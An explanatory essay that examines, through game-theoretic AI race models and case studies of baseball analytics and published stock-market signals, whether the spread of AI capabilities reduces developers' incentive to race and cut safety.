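# Whether widespread AI adoption shrinks competitive advantage and weakens the incentive to race

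## Why being first matters in models of an AI race

In an AI race, several companies or governments each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. Economists and safety researchers study such races because a competitor that fears losing has a reason to shorten its tests or release a system it does not yet understand. Their models usually assume that whoever succeeds first gains a large benefit. If AI capabilities spread so fast that nobody can hold an advantage for long, both that assumption and the reason to rush look doubtful.

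People in the industry describe a pressure much like the one in the models. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported insiders' view that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals) and monitoring (watching what they do) well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His colleague Leo Gao went further in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026): "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The dilemma in that headline is that every company might prefer a slower race, but none wants to slow down alone.

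In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the whole picture of a race is mistaken. They say that knowledge about AI leaks through published papers, copied model outputs and researchers who change employers, so a leader's progress also helps its rivals. They see no finish line, and few of the network effects (a product growing more useful as more people use it) that would let an early seller keep its market. They therefore think a temporary lead brings minimal rewards. If they are right about the leaks, a rival who can copy quickly leaves the leader with less to win, but also stays closer behind, which gives the leader a reason to hurry.

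### Prize, lead and decisiveness

For example, two cafés want to open in a new railway station, and each must first fit out a kiosk. The prize is how much better off a café is if it opens first than if the other one does. If there is only one lease, the loser gets nothing, so the prize is large. If there are two, the second café still makes a living, so the prize is only the better spot. If customers formed a habit in the opening weeks and never tried the other café, the first would have a first-mover advantage, which is a benefit that later arrivals cannot obtain soon, or at all.

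The lead is the distance between first and second, say three weeks of building work. Decisiveness is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A one-day lead is enough to win if the station signs with whoever finishes first, but a three-week lead may hardly matter if a panel tastes the coffee and treats readiness as one consideration among several. Either owner could cut corners by skipping the gas inspection to save time. The danger is a shared hazard because a fire would close the whole station.

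Now a supplier starts selling ready-made kiosks, and the slower café catches up within days. This spread of a capability from those who first had it to their competitors is called diffusion. Both owners can relax if the station also makes room for two kiosks, but if it still offers only one lease, they now have more reason to skip the inspection.

Diffusion also affects two groups, adopters and developers. Adopters are the firms, teams, people and governments that use AI built by someone else, while developers are the organisations that build the most capable models. Two law firms that subscribe to the same model gain no edge over each other from it, even if it saves them both many hours. The developer selling the subscriptions may still be doing better than ever, because it sells to both. Conversely, a rival developer that gives away an equally good model may drive the first developer's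 prices down sharply before most law firms have adopted any AI. Adoption figures alone are therefore a poor measure of how much developers still stand to gain from racing.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguished two effects he expected if developers published their code and methods. Existing techniques would spread faster through the economy, which he considered mostly good. More developers would also end up near the frontier, which worried him.

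### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) uses game theory to model an AI race, and later researchers have extended the model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

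Each unit of safety therefore reduces a team's speed by one unit. A team with capability 0.8 that chooses safety 0.5 scores 0.3. A weaker team with capability 0.6 can beat it by choosing safety 0.2, for a score of 0.4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so in this case there is a 20% chance that it does and an 80% chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

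Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. If e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In this model, enmity therefore equals what a team gains by winning rather than seeing a rival win, since 1 − (1 − e) = e.

In these models, a team can have high enmity towards a rival it likes. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high because the competitors are old rivals or because the technology would greatly benefit whoever holds it. They add that even bitter rivals would be unlikely to take extreme risks over a next-generation tank.

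Enmity is the gap in value between a developer's own success and a rival's, divided by the gap between its own success and a disaster. Suppose a developer's own success is worth 10 to it, a rival's success 4, and a disaster 0. Enmity is then (10 − 4)/(10 − 0), or 0.6. If diffusion lowers the value of its own success to 8 and raises the value of a rival's to 6, enmity falls to 0.25, although its own success is still worth four-fifths of what it was.

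The model's last parameter, mu, sets how widely the teams' capabilities can vary. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and mu. Capability mostly decides the race when mu is large, so taking risks helps a team little, but when mu is small the teams are so alike that risk-taking decides it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, treats mu as how hard the technology is to build relative to how hard it is to make fully safe.

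Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team gains by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

### When everyone can see the lead

In the first case, every team knows every team's capability. The lead, L, is the gap in capability between the first team and the second. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just under s − L. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − L. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), the chance s that the leader's AI works multiplied by 1 − e, the value of that success to a loser.

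Undercutting pays when s − L is greater than s(1 − e), which rearranges to s greater than L/e. A leader that wants to stay in front can therefore afford a safety level of L/e and no more, up to the maximum of 1:

safety of the leader = lead ÷ enmity

The second team never wins in this equilibrium, but the threat that it will overtake the leader keeps the leader's precautions down. The two teams have exactly equal scores, with the second team at a lower safety level. If the leader added another round of tests, the second team would overtake the leader and run its own, riskier project.

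The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1 give a safety of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

| Lead | Enmity (the prize) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 94% |

Halving the prize alone lowers the risk from 70% to 40%, while halving the lead alone raises it to 85%. Halving both leaves it at 70%. Diffusion therefore makes this race safer only if it shrinks the prize by a larger fraction than it shrinks the lead. The bottom row shows the bad case, in which a follower has almost caught up while half of the original prize remains.

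### When nobody knows who is ahead

The teams may instead know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was a fair description of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

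Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by mu, and each extra bit of chance is worth s × e, the difference between winning and losing a race that ends well. Against this, the team has made its own project slightly more dangerous, which matters only in the 1/n of cases where it wins. The gain and the loss balance when se/mu = 1/n, which gives

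s = mu/(en)

or full safety if mu is at least as large as en. With mu and e both equal to 1, two teams choose safety of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Four teams choose 0.25 and face 75%. Each of the four is less likely to win, so it bears less of the risk that its own haste creates, while the reward for haste is the same as before.

With these numbers, disaster is more likely if the same teams can all see one another's capabilities. The average chance is then 67% with two teams and 80% with four. Adding teams raises the risk here because it shrinks the expected gap between first and second. With n teams and a capability range of mu, that gap is mu/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a fifth with four.

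*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a quite different model but reaches a similar conclusion about crowding. In the model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. The more firms there are, the larger the share they devote to speed. Past a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Under these assumptions, a poor prize is not always enough to stop developers from racing. If diffusion makes entry cheaper, the number of competitors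 may rise faster than the prize falls.

### How much a small lead is worth

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, by however little. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that certainty with odds. Two competitors with scores k₁ and k₂ meet, and the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. Take a score advantage of 0.1. With m = 1 it gives a 52% chance of winning, hardly better than a coin toss. With m = 10 it gives 73%, and with m = 50 it gives 99%. As m grows without limit the result becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, with the leader's safety again equal to the lead divided by enmity. The three find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a corner cut buys more.

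They illustrate the point with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say what an extra year's work would achieve, and scientists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union kept publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready. Spending rose sharply, and the United States later went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. This is only one case, and many things besides decisiveness changed between 1940 and 1942, most importantly the war.

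Decisiveness matters a good deal for diffusion because it affects how much safety remains when the lead disappears. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, a lead of zero means safety of zero, however small the prize. This implausible result comes from assuming that the smallest advantage guarantees a win. If an advantage only improves the odds, two equal rivals keep some safety. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by m/4 times the cut, and each unit of probability is again worth s × e. The added danger counts only in the half of cases where the team that made the cut wins. The gain and the added danger balance at s = 2/(m·e), up to the maximum of 1.

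With enmity at 1, two exactly equal rivals face an 80% chance of disaster when decisiveness is 10 and a 50% chance when it is 4. At 2 or below, they take no risks. Equality between rivals therefore does not necessarily lead to disaster. The danger depends on the size of the prize and how likely a last-minute sprint is to win it.

### What diffusion changes, and what the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues recommended lowering enmity and listed sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to do it. This is a sensible way to lower enmity, but it also shortens the lead, which is in the numerator of their formula.

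Four years later, Bostrom argued that openness could make an AI race closer but could also calm it. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. If the last part of the safety work takes six months after the rest of the system is running, a developer with rivals close behind may have to choose between doing that work and staying in front. Yet Bostrom also thought that a lasting commitment to openness could reduce the motive to put speed before safety, because developers would feel that they would share fully in the benefits even if they lost. Since the first effect comes from sharing the means of building AI and the second from sharing its benefits, a policy could produce one effect without the other.

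In the no-information formula, two teams with a mu of 1 and an enmity of 1 face a 50% chance of disaster. If diffusion brings in two more teams, the risk rises to 75%. If it also halves the prize, the risk falls back to 50%. But the range of ability should also narrow if everyone works from the same published methods, and halving mu to reflect this returns the risk to 75%. Decisiveness may rise too, since Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and a method that has spread is one that everybody knows to work. The net effect on safety depends on how far each quantity moves, so it can't be inferred just from the fact that capabilities are spreading.

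The model is also very simple. It has one winner, whereas several developers may sell comparable systems and divide the market. It has one finish line, which Arbel and Tokson dispute because a company that comes second this spring may come first in the autumn, so losing once matters less. Each team also chooses its safety level once, before the race, and cannot slow down when a rival does or after an accident. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms adjust their speed at every moment, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the incentive to win the prize from each developer's neglect of the harm it could do to others.

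Some of the 2013 model's omissions make a fast-spreading technology look better than it is, while others make it look worse. In the model, teams never gain by waiting. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, but also that firms may wait to learn from a rival's experiments. Cheap imitation should make waiting more attractive.

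In the original set-up, only the winner can cause a disaster, but once a capability has spread, the runner-up can too. Emery-Xu and colleagues include this possibility in their model. When competitors know nothing about their capabilities and enmity is 1, giving winner and loser equal weight in the final risk halves the safety level each chooses, because each now bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. Among states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds a case in which a moderately adversarial laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up.

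None of these models determines how large the prize and the lead are, or how fast each shrinks as a capability spreads. That evidence has to come from cases where an advantage became widely shared, and the cases below examine how the prize and the lead changed. Baseball comes first because its teams compete for the same total number of wins every season and keep unusually good records of who was ahead.

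## Baseball after every team hired analysts

The 30 teams in Major League Baseball (MLB) have very unequal budgets. From 1995 to 2001, teams with above-average payrolls won 98% of all postseason games, according to Emory Economics Review's *The Moneyball Effect*. The Oakland Athletics then built a winning team on a payroll of $41 million, less than a third of what teams like the New York Yankees spent. Their general manager, Billy Beane, used statistics to find good players whom other teams underpaid. Michael Lewis explained the method in his 2003 bestseller *Moneyball*, and the other teams copied it.

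### The skill that other teams underpaid

A batter helps his team by reaching base instead of making an out, and by hitting the ball far enough to advance several bases at once. On-base percentage measures how often he reaches base:

on-base percentage = (hits + walks + times hit by a pitch) ÷ (at-bats + walks + times hit by a pitch + sacrifice flies)

A walk is the free pass to first base that a batter earns when the pitcher throws four pitches outside the strike zone. A sacrifice fly is an out that lets a teammate score. At-bats are, roughly, the turns that end in none of these ways. Slugging percentage measures power:

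slugging percentage = (singles + 2 × doubles + 3 × triples + 4 × home runs) ÷ at-bats

Walks do not count towards slugging. Suppose two batters each have 600 turns. The first walks 30 times and makes 160 hits, including 30 doubles and 30 home runs. The second walks 100 times and makes 130 hits, including 25 doubles and 10 home runs. The first has a much higher slugging percentage, .491 against .370, but the second has a higher on-base percentage, .383 against .317. The second makes 40 fewer outs, and since a team gets 27 outs in a normal game, that gives his teammates about a game and a half of extra batting over the season.

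In 2006 the economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer tested whether teams had mispriced these skills. Their paper, *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, compares two regressions, which estimate how much an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay the same. One relates each skill to winning, using 150 team-seasons. The other relates each skill to a batter's salary the following year, allowing for playing time, fielding position and contract status. Audette (2020) reprints their estimates in *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer's "An Economic Evaluation"*. The table converts them into the effect of ten extra points (.010).

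| Ten extra points of | Extra wins per season | Extra pay, 2000–2003 | Extra pay, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-base percentage | 3.3 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Slugging percentage | 1.5 | 2.5% | 2.2% |

Before the book could affect salaries, ten points of on-base percentage brought more than twice as many wins as ten points of slugging, yet teams paid only about a third as much for them. A team could win three more games by spending roughly 0.8% more on its batters to get players who reached base more often. Getting the same wins from power required spending 5% to 6% more. Rich teams could afford to pay for power, which left Oakland to buy wins more cheaply through on-base percentage.

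In 2004 the order of the two prices reversed, as one would expect if rivals had read the book. But the evidence for that year is thin. It covers 340 players, and the true pay rise for ten points of on-base percentage could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%.

### How quickly the advantage disappeared

Rotman Insights Hub's *Why the 'Moneyball advantage' is not always a home run* reports that Ramy Elitzur, an accounting professor at the University of Toronto, counted how many teams used the Moneyball method between 1985 and 2013. Only two teams used it from 1997 to 2001, five did by 2002, and more than 75% did by 2013. The advantage from using it was largest up to 2003 and gone by 2008.

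In a review for Baseball Prospectus, the economist Michael Wenz notes that analysts such as Bill James and Pete Palmer had documented the value of on-base percentage by the mid-1980s. Any team could have read their work, but hardly any acted on it for nearly twenty years. Publication alone did not persuade teams to use the idea. Once Oakland had shown that it won games, and a bestseller had explained how, the delay fell to about five years.

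Oakland also seems to have lost its advantage before every team had adopted the method. One likely reason is that a bargain lasts only until a few wealthy bidders notice it. Similarly, a published stock-market signal can fade before every trader uses it.

Some of the teams that followed may even have lost by copying. In *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, Baumer and Zimbalist (2014) used salaries through 2012 to compare each skill's effect on pay with its effect on scoring. For drawing walks, the ratio of the two rose from 0.48 in 1998–2002 to 1.04 in 2003–2007, then fell to 0.83. They interpreted the peak as an overreaction, during which a manager who ignored the new statistics might briefly have done better than one who followed them. They also think *Moneyball* sped up a change that had been under way for decades. They estimate that a walk rate ten points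 higher added about $36,000 to an average free-agent outfielder's annual pay in 2000 and about $125,000 in 2010.

### Did teams ever get the price wrong?

The results in Audette's undergraduate thesis at the University of Vermont match Hakes and Sauer's for 2000–2004 but not for later years. In his data, ten extra points of on-base percentage raised pay by about 1.5% in 2005–2008 and 1.1% in 2009–2012, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The effect rose back to 3.6% in 2013–2017, and Audette concludes that the correction did not last.

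The disagreement may partly come from whose pay Audette measured. A team sets a player's salary almost alone for his first three years, and arbitration decides it for the next three. He then becomes a free agent, who can sign with the highest bidder. Audette could not reliably tell these groups apart, so he used age as a substitute. Daniel Brown, Charles Link and Seth Rubin, in the 2015 study that Wenz reviews, did separate them, and found that on-base percentage began to raise pay regularly in 2003, but only for free agents. Congdon-Hohman and Lanning (2017), in *Beyond Moneyball*, looked only at free agents and found that teams rewarded power but not on-base skill in 1998–2000, and clearly rewarded on-base skill by 2008–2010. Free agents' pay is better evidence here because competing teams set it.

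Yashiki and Nakazono (2021), in *Moneyball Revisited*, a discussion paper from the research institute of Japan's Cabinet Office, object to the original comparison because a point of slugging percentage is not equivalent to a point of on-base percentage. Slugging percentage varies about twice as much from team to team, so they measure each skill relative to its own typical spread. On this scale, slugging and on-base percentage mattered about equally for winning up to 2003 (0.44 and 0.42), and slugging mattered more afterwards (0.43 against 0.27). Because pay moved towards on-base percentage, they suggest that *Moneyball* may have made salaries less efficient.

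Their measure is reasonable, but a team looking for bargains wants to know what it pays for each extra win, which can be estimated roughly from their figures. Up to 2003, the effect on the logarithm of pay was 0.21 for slugging and 0.03 for on-base percentage. Dividing each by its effect on winning shows that teams paid almost seven times as much for a win from slugging as for one from on-base percentage. From 2004 the two prices were within about 15% of each other. If pay is measured in dollars instead, on-base skill was overpriced by about two-thirds in the later period, which supports their worry about those years. Both versions show that on-base skill was a large bargain before 2004 but not afterwards.

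### What teams did next

Baseball's thirty teams each play 162 games, so they share 2,430 wins a season however well they choose their players. Oakland lost its lead when other teams adopted its method, but a win was worth as much as before, so every team still had a reason to look for the next advantage. Elitzur told Rotman Insights Hub that the book had started "a new arms race" and that "There was no way out."

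Petti (2015) wrote in *How MLB teams can get the most out of analytics* that virtually every front office now used advanced analysis, if only to keep up, though some had one analyst and others "an army". INFORMS (2021), the professional society for operations research, described teams hiring many more analysts to handle large amounts of new data and keep their edge. The Los Angeles Dodgers' staff included ten quantitative analysts and five who specialised in performance science. Baumer and Zimbalist note that front offices now guard their findings closely, so the next good idea may spread more slowly than on-base percentage did.

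Some of the new advantages came from fielding. Teams learned where each batter tended to hit the ball and moved their infielders there, until the league restricted the practice. INFORMS (2025) describes how quickly teams got around the restriction, for example by bringing the right fielder in and moving the left fielder back.

Others came from pitch design, in which a pitcher reshapes his pitches using tracking equipment. He throws, checks the ball's speed, spin and movement on a screen, changes his grip or delivery, and throws again. Ball tracking reached professional teams in the mid-2000s, and portable devices later brought it into everyday practice. Fastballs fell from 60% to 48% of all pitches between 2008 and 2024 as pitchers turned to pitches that curve or dip, according to the league's report on pitcher injuries (MLB, 2024).

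Baumer and Zimbalist used official payroll records and found no trend toward money deciding more games as teams came to use similar methods. Differences in payroll accounted for 30% of the variation in teams' winning percentages in 1998–2002, 26% in 2003–2007 and 17% in 2008–2012. A team with twice the average payroll could expect about 17 more wins than an average team in the first period and 12 more in the last. Hakes and Sauer thought they saw money becoming more important, which one might expect because rich teams would stop wasting it.

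Championships give a different impression. The Conversation's *Pandemic Moneyball* reported in 2021 that eight of the ten teams in the previous five World Series, the championship finals, were in the top third for payroll. The sample is small, and it uses the teams' 2021 payrolls, which their success may have raised. Small teams lost the advantage they had from analysis, but it is less clear that this advantage passed to rich teams.

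### Pitch speed and injured arms

The search for new advantages may also have harmed pitchers' health. The average four-seam fastball, the standard fast pitch, sped up from 91.3 miles per hour in 2008 to 94.2 in 2024. Teams placed pitchers on the injured list 212 times in 2005 and 485 times in 2024, and the days pitchers spent there rose from 13,666 to 32,257, TribLive reported. Operations in the major and minor leagues on the ulnar collateral ligament, which stabilises the inside of the elbow, rose from 104 in 2010 to 281 in 2024. Recovery usually takes more than a year. About a quarter of major-league pitchers had had the ligament reconstructed by 2015, according to *Incidence of Ulnar Collateral Ligament Surgery and Revision in Baseball Players*.

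The league interviewed more than 200 surgeons, coaches, trainers, former pitchers and club officials for its report. They overwhelmingly blamed the pursuit of speed, which one surgeon called "the velocity arms race", along with the pursuit of spin and movement and the habit of throwing every pitch as hard as possible.

They describe something like a race with a small lead. As training methods spread, minor-league pitchers improved, and the gap between the weakest pitchers on a major-league roster and their replacements narrowed. The average club used 22.8 pitchers in 2010 and 32.5 in 2024. A place on the roster is still worth a great deal, so pitchers who can easily lose theirs accept a higher risk of injury to keep it. One coach said that throwing harder raises injuries among pitchers as a whole but is "a smart choice" for each of them. A front-office executive said that clubs reason similarly.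 Of a hundred young pitchers, perhaps ninety will never reach the majors anyway, so a club trains all of them to the limit and accepts that more will get hurt.

A club that hurries a prospect benefits now, while the damage may appear years later, perhaps after the responsible executive has left. MLB calls this a potential moral hazard but notes many cases of clubs resting their young stars at the height of a closely contested season. Surgery may also encourage risk, since some pitchers assume that doctors can fix any injury. *Management of Ulnar Collateral Ligament Injuries of the Elbow*, a review of the medical literature, reports that between 67% and 87% of major-league pitchers regain their previous level after surgery.

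The strongest evidence in the case links pitch speed to elbow strain. Laboratory studies show that any given pitcher puts more stress on his elbow at 95 miles per hour than at 94. The league's report also cites a 2024 analysis by Oeding and colleagues, which found that faster pitches, more sliders, and more fastball spin and sideways movement best predicted later injury.

Speed is only part of the explanation, though. *Exploratory Velocity-Adjusted Upper-Extremity Loading Profiles in Fastball Pitching* examined 411 fastballs from 100 mostly college-level pitchers. A model that included speed, age and other factors explained only about half of the variation in elbow load. *Sidearm Deliveries Are Associated With Lower Shoulder and Elbow Injury Burden*, which covers 927 major-league pitchers from 2020 to 2025, links sidearm throwing with good performance as well as a lower injury burden. If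 the delivery itself is the cause, pitchers could reduce their risk without becoming easier to hit, but sidearm pitchers may differ from the rest in other ways.

The long-term trend in pitcher injuries is harder to interpret. Larger medical staffs and better scans may find injuries that earlier doctors missed, and the interrupted 2020 season may have left pitchers poorly prepared. Injured-list placements reached a three-year low in 2024, even though fastballs were slightly faster than in 2023. Japanese professionals throw about three miles per hour slower than Americans and reportedly injure their elbows less, but the two leagues record injuries too differently for a fair comparison.

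Faster pitching is probably a cause of the rise in injuries, but it is less certain that shared analytics caused the increase in speed. Pitchers had good reasons to throw hard before anyone could measure spin, and the league's conclusions are based mainly on interviews. A stronger test would compare injuries at clubs that adopted pitch tracking early with those at clubs that adopted it late.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

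The spread of analytics cannot shrink the total prize in baseball because the number of wins is fixed, whereas an AI developer's prize can shrink if cheap copies drive down its prices. Baseball therefore shows what can happen when a lead shrinks and the prize does not, but it offers little evidence about whether a smaller prize would have made teams compete less intensely.

Baseball teams also know what they are competing for and when the season ends, and a team that finishes last starts the next season level with the others. AI developers have no agreed finish line, and a company that falls behind may run out of money before it gets another chance. The league can also change the rules for all 30 clubs at once. MLB suggests limiting how often clubs may replace their pitchers, so that durable pitchers become more valuable and no club has to hold back while its rivals do not. No regulator has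 that authority over AI developers in every country.

The largest difference between baseball and the race models is who gets hurt. A torn ligament harms one pitcher and weakens his club, and its rivals may benefit. In the race models, a disaster also harms the competitors who were careful. Baseball's injuries were common enough to count, and most injured pitchers could return, so the league had twenty years of records to study before it proposed new rules. When competitors share a hazard, the first serious accident could come before anyone has comparable records.

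## Stock-market signals after publication

When Oakland's method spread through baseball, each win was still worth as much as before. Stock-market signals are different because the investors who use them change the prices they are trying to predict. As more investors use a signal, the profit from it shrinks for everyone.

A return predictor, or signal, is a measurable fact about a company that has tended to precede unusually good or bad returns on its shares. A well-known example is momentum, the tendency of shares that beat the market over the past year to keep beating it. To measure a predictor's value, researchers rank stocks by it each month, buy the most promising fifth and sell short the least promising fifth, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market affects both groups, so the difference between their returns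 mostly reflects the signal.

Suppose a signal correctly predicts that a $100 share will be worth $102 in a month. The only investor who knows this earns 2%. If many funds know it, they bid the price up to perhaps $101.50 on the first morning, and anyone who buys after that earns about 0.5%. The forecast is just as accurate, but most of the gain has gone to people who already owned the share.

### Returns before and after publication

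McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. They compared each predictor's returns during the years the original study covered, in the gap between those years and publication (56 months on average), and after publication. The average portfolio based on a predictor earned 0.58% a month during the original years. Relative to that return, it earned 26% less in the gap and 58% less after publication.

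The gap makes it possible to separate the effect of luck from that of trading. Researchers try many signals and publish the ones that worked, so part of any published success is luck, which should disappear as soon as new data arrive, whether or not anyone has read the paper. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that luck can explain. Luck may explain less, since some investors see drafts and start trading early. On this reasoning, trading by informed readers explains at least the other 32 percentage points.

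At these average rates, a signal that earned 10% a year in the original study would earn 7.4% after the study's data end and 4.2% after publication. Luck accounts for at most 2.6 of the 5.8 percentage points lost, and informed trading for at least 3.2. If trading on the signal costs a constant 3% a year, the investor's profit after costs falls from 7% to 1.2%. That is a drop of 83%, compared with 58% before costs.

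Other trading data support this account. After publication, short sellers concentrated more on the stocks that the predictors marked as overpriced. The gap in short selling between the two sides of the average portfolio roughly tripled, from 0.14% to 0.46% of a company's shares. Returns also fell most for the predictors that had been most profitable, as one would expect if funds pursued the largest gains.

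The decline took years. If luck were the main cause, most of the drop would have come within months. Returns held up for the first twelve months after the original data ended and were lowest in the third and fourth years after publication. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) estimates that returns had fallen by about 25% three years after the original sample, 40% after five years and 50% after ten.

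Signals published later seem to have faded more. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) measures 72 signals by their Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by how much that return fluctuates. For each year later that a signal was published, it lost an additional five percentage points of its original ratio. Followers may have become quicker, or researchers may have been running out of strong signals. The study also found that signals became more complicated over time, which is suggestive evidence for the second explanation.

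### Why some of the profit survives

Investors stop trading on a signal when the remaining profit no longer covers the cost and the risk. The risk is considerable even when the signal is right. A fund that shorts a share at $50 because it is worth $40 loses money if the price first goes to $70, and its clients may withdraw their money before the price comes down. McLean and Pontiff found that signals kept more of their returns after publication when they relied on stocks with large company-specific price swings, which a fund cannot easily offset with other holdings.

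Company size also matters, because small companies' shares are expensive to trade and a large fund cannot buy many without moving the price. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) used about 200 published predictors to separate the effect of company size from the effect of time. The table gives the median monthly return before trading costs.

| Period | All stocks | Largest stocks, making up 90% of market value |
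|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

A typical portfolio replaces about 40% of its holdings on each side every month, so even modest trading costs come to around 0.2% a month, about as much as the 0.19% return left in the market as a whole. Among large companies, the best of the 200 predictors earned 0.66% a month after 2005, but Chen and Welch cut that to 0.06% after adjusting for the luck involved in ranking first among so many. They conclude that published signals have been useless this century to managers who avoid very small companies. An investor with unusually low costs may still make money from them.

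### How much of the decline is due to trading?

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 predictors of stock returns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Returns there fell by 62% to 66%, depending on how much weight large companies received. Jacobs and Müller suggest that investors elsewhere could read the same research, but barriers to trading kept them from exploiting the signals. A decline sometimes appeared abroad too when they looked only at large companies, or at signals that had been equally profitable in the main foreign markets.

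Jacobs and Müller also give luck a smaller role than McLean and Pontiff do. After the original studies' data ended, the signals still earned about two-thirds as much in the major foreign markets as they had originally earned in America. No researcher had picked the signals using those foreign returns, so luck cannot explain them. Jacobs and Müller therefore think that trading probably caused even the early part of the American decline.

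Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on whether publication itself weakens a signal. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios by computer for any that had predicted returns in the same years as a published signal. Afterwards, the published signals kept 53% of their returns and the ratios found by the search kept 51%, although most of those ratios had never been the subject of a paper. When they allowed for a general weakening of all signals after 2004, the separate drop at the end of the original sample disappeared for most predictors. By 2004, the internet and cheaper trading had made it easier for funds to find and use all kinds of signals.

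This objection is serious but not decisive. McLean and Pontiff compared predictors with one another within the same month, which removes any general trend, and still found a 53% drop after publication. The signals found by computer are also an imperfect comparison, because many express the same ideas as the published ones. Funds that traded on a published ratio could also have reduced the returns from similar unpublished ratios.

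In *Efficient Scholars*, Shanaev and Ghimire (2021) counted academic articles on ten famous stock-market patterns. They found that academic attention explained the patterns' decline better than anything else they tested, and that institutional trading added no significant explanatory power. But articles cannot move a price unless somebody trades, so their fund-based measure of institutional trading probably missed much of the relevant trading.

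*Publication Effect* (Ivković and Zekhnini, 2026) provides more direct evidence that investors learned from the journals. It examines 34 signals based on company accounts, focusing on the three days around each release of new figures. Before a signal was published in a journal, stocks with favourable signals beat those with unfavourable ones by only 0.19% in those days, then drifted further ahead over the following months. After publication, the three-day difference was 0.67%, and hardly any drift followed. The signals predicted company earnings just as well as before, so the change was in how quickly investors reacted.

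The dispute over publication matters less for a race than it may seem, because a capability spread to competitors and became less profitable whether funds learned from journals or benefited from cheaper computers. The conclusion would differ only if the decline were due to luck, which fits poorly with a decline that took a decade. But the smaller profit did not end the competition. A fund that once had months to act on a company's accounts now had days, which gave it a new reason to be quick, and high-frequency traders have taken competition on speed much further.

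### Language models that read the news

Large language models such as ChatGPT gave investors a cheap new way to interpret company news. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023, revised October 2025) tested whether trading on these interpretations would have made money. Lopez-Lira and Tang collected about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and judge whether each headline was good, bad or unclear for the company's share price in the short term. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have memorised what happened next.

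The main strategy used news from outside trading hours, buying shares in companies with good headlines when the market opened, shorting those with bad ones, and closing the positions at the end of the day. Most of the price change had already happened by the opening, but prices tended to drift further in the same direction. The strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day from this drift before costs, including 0.26 percentage points from bad news. The drift was larger for small companies.

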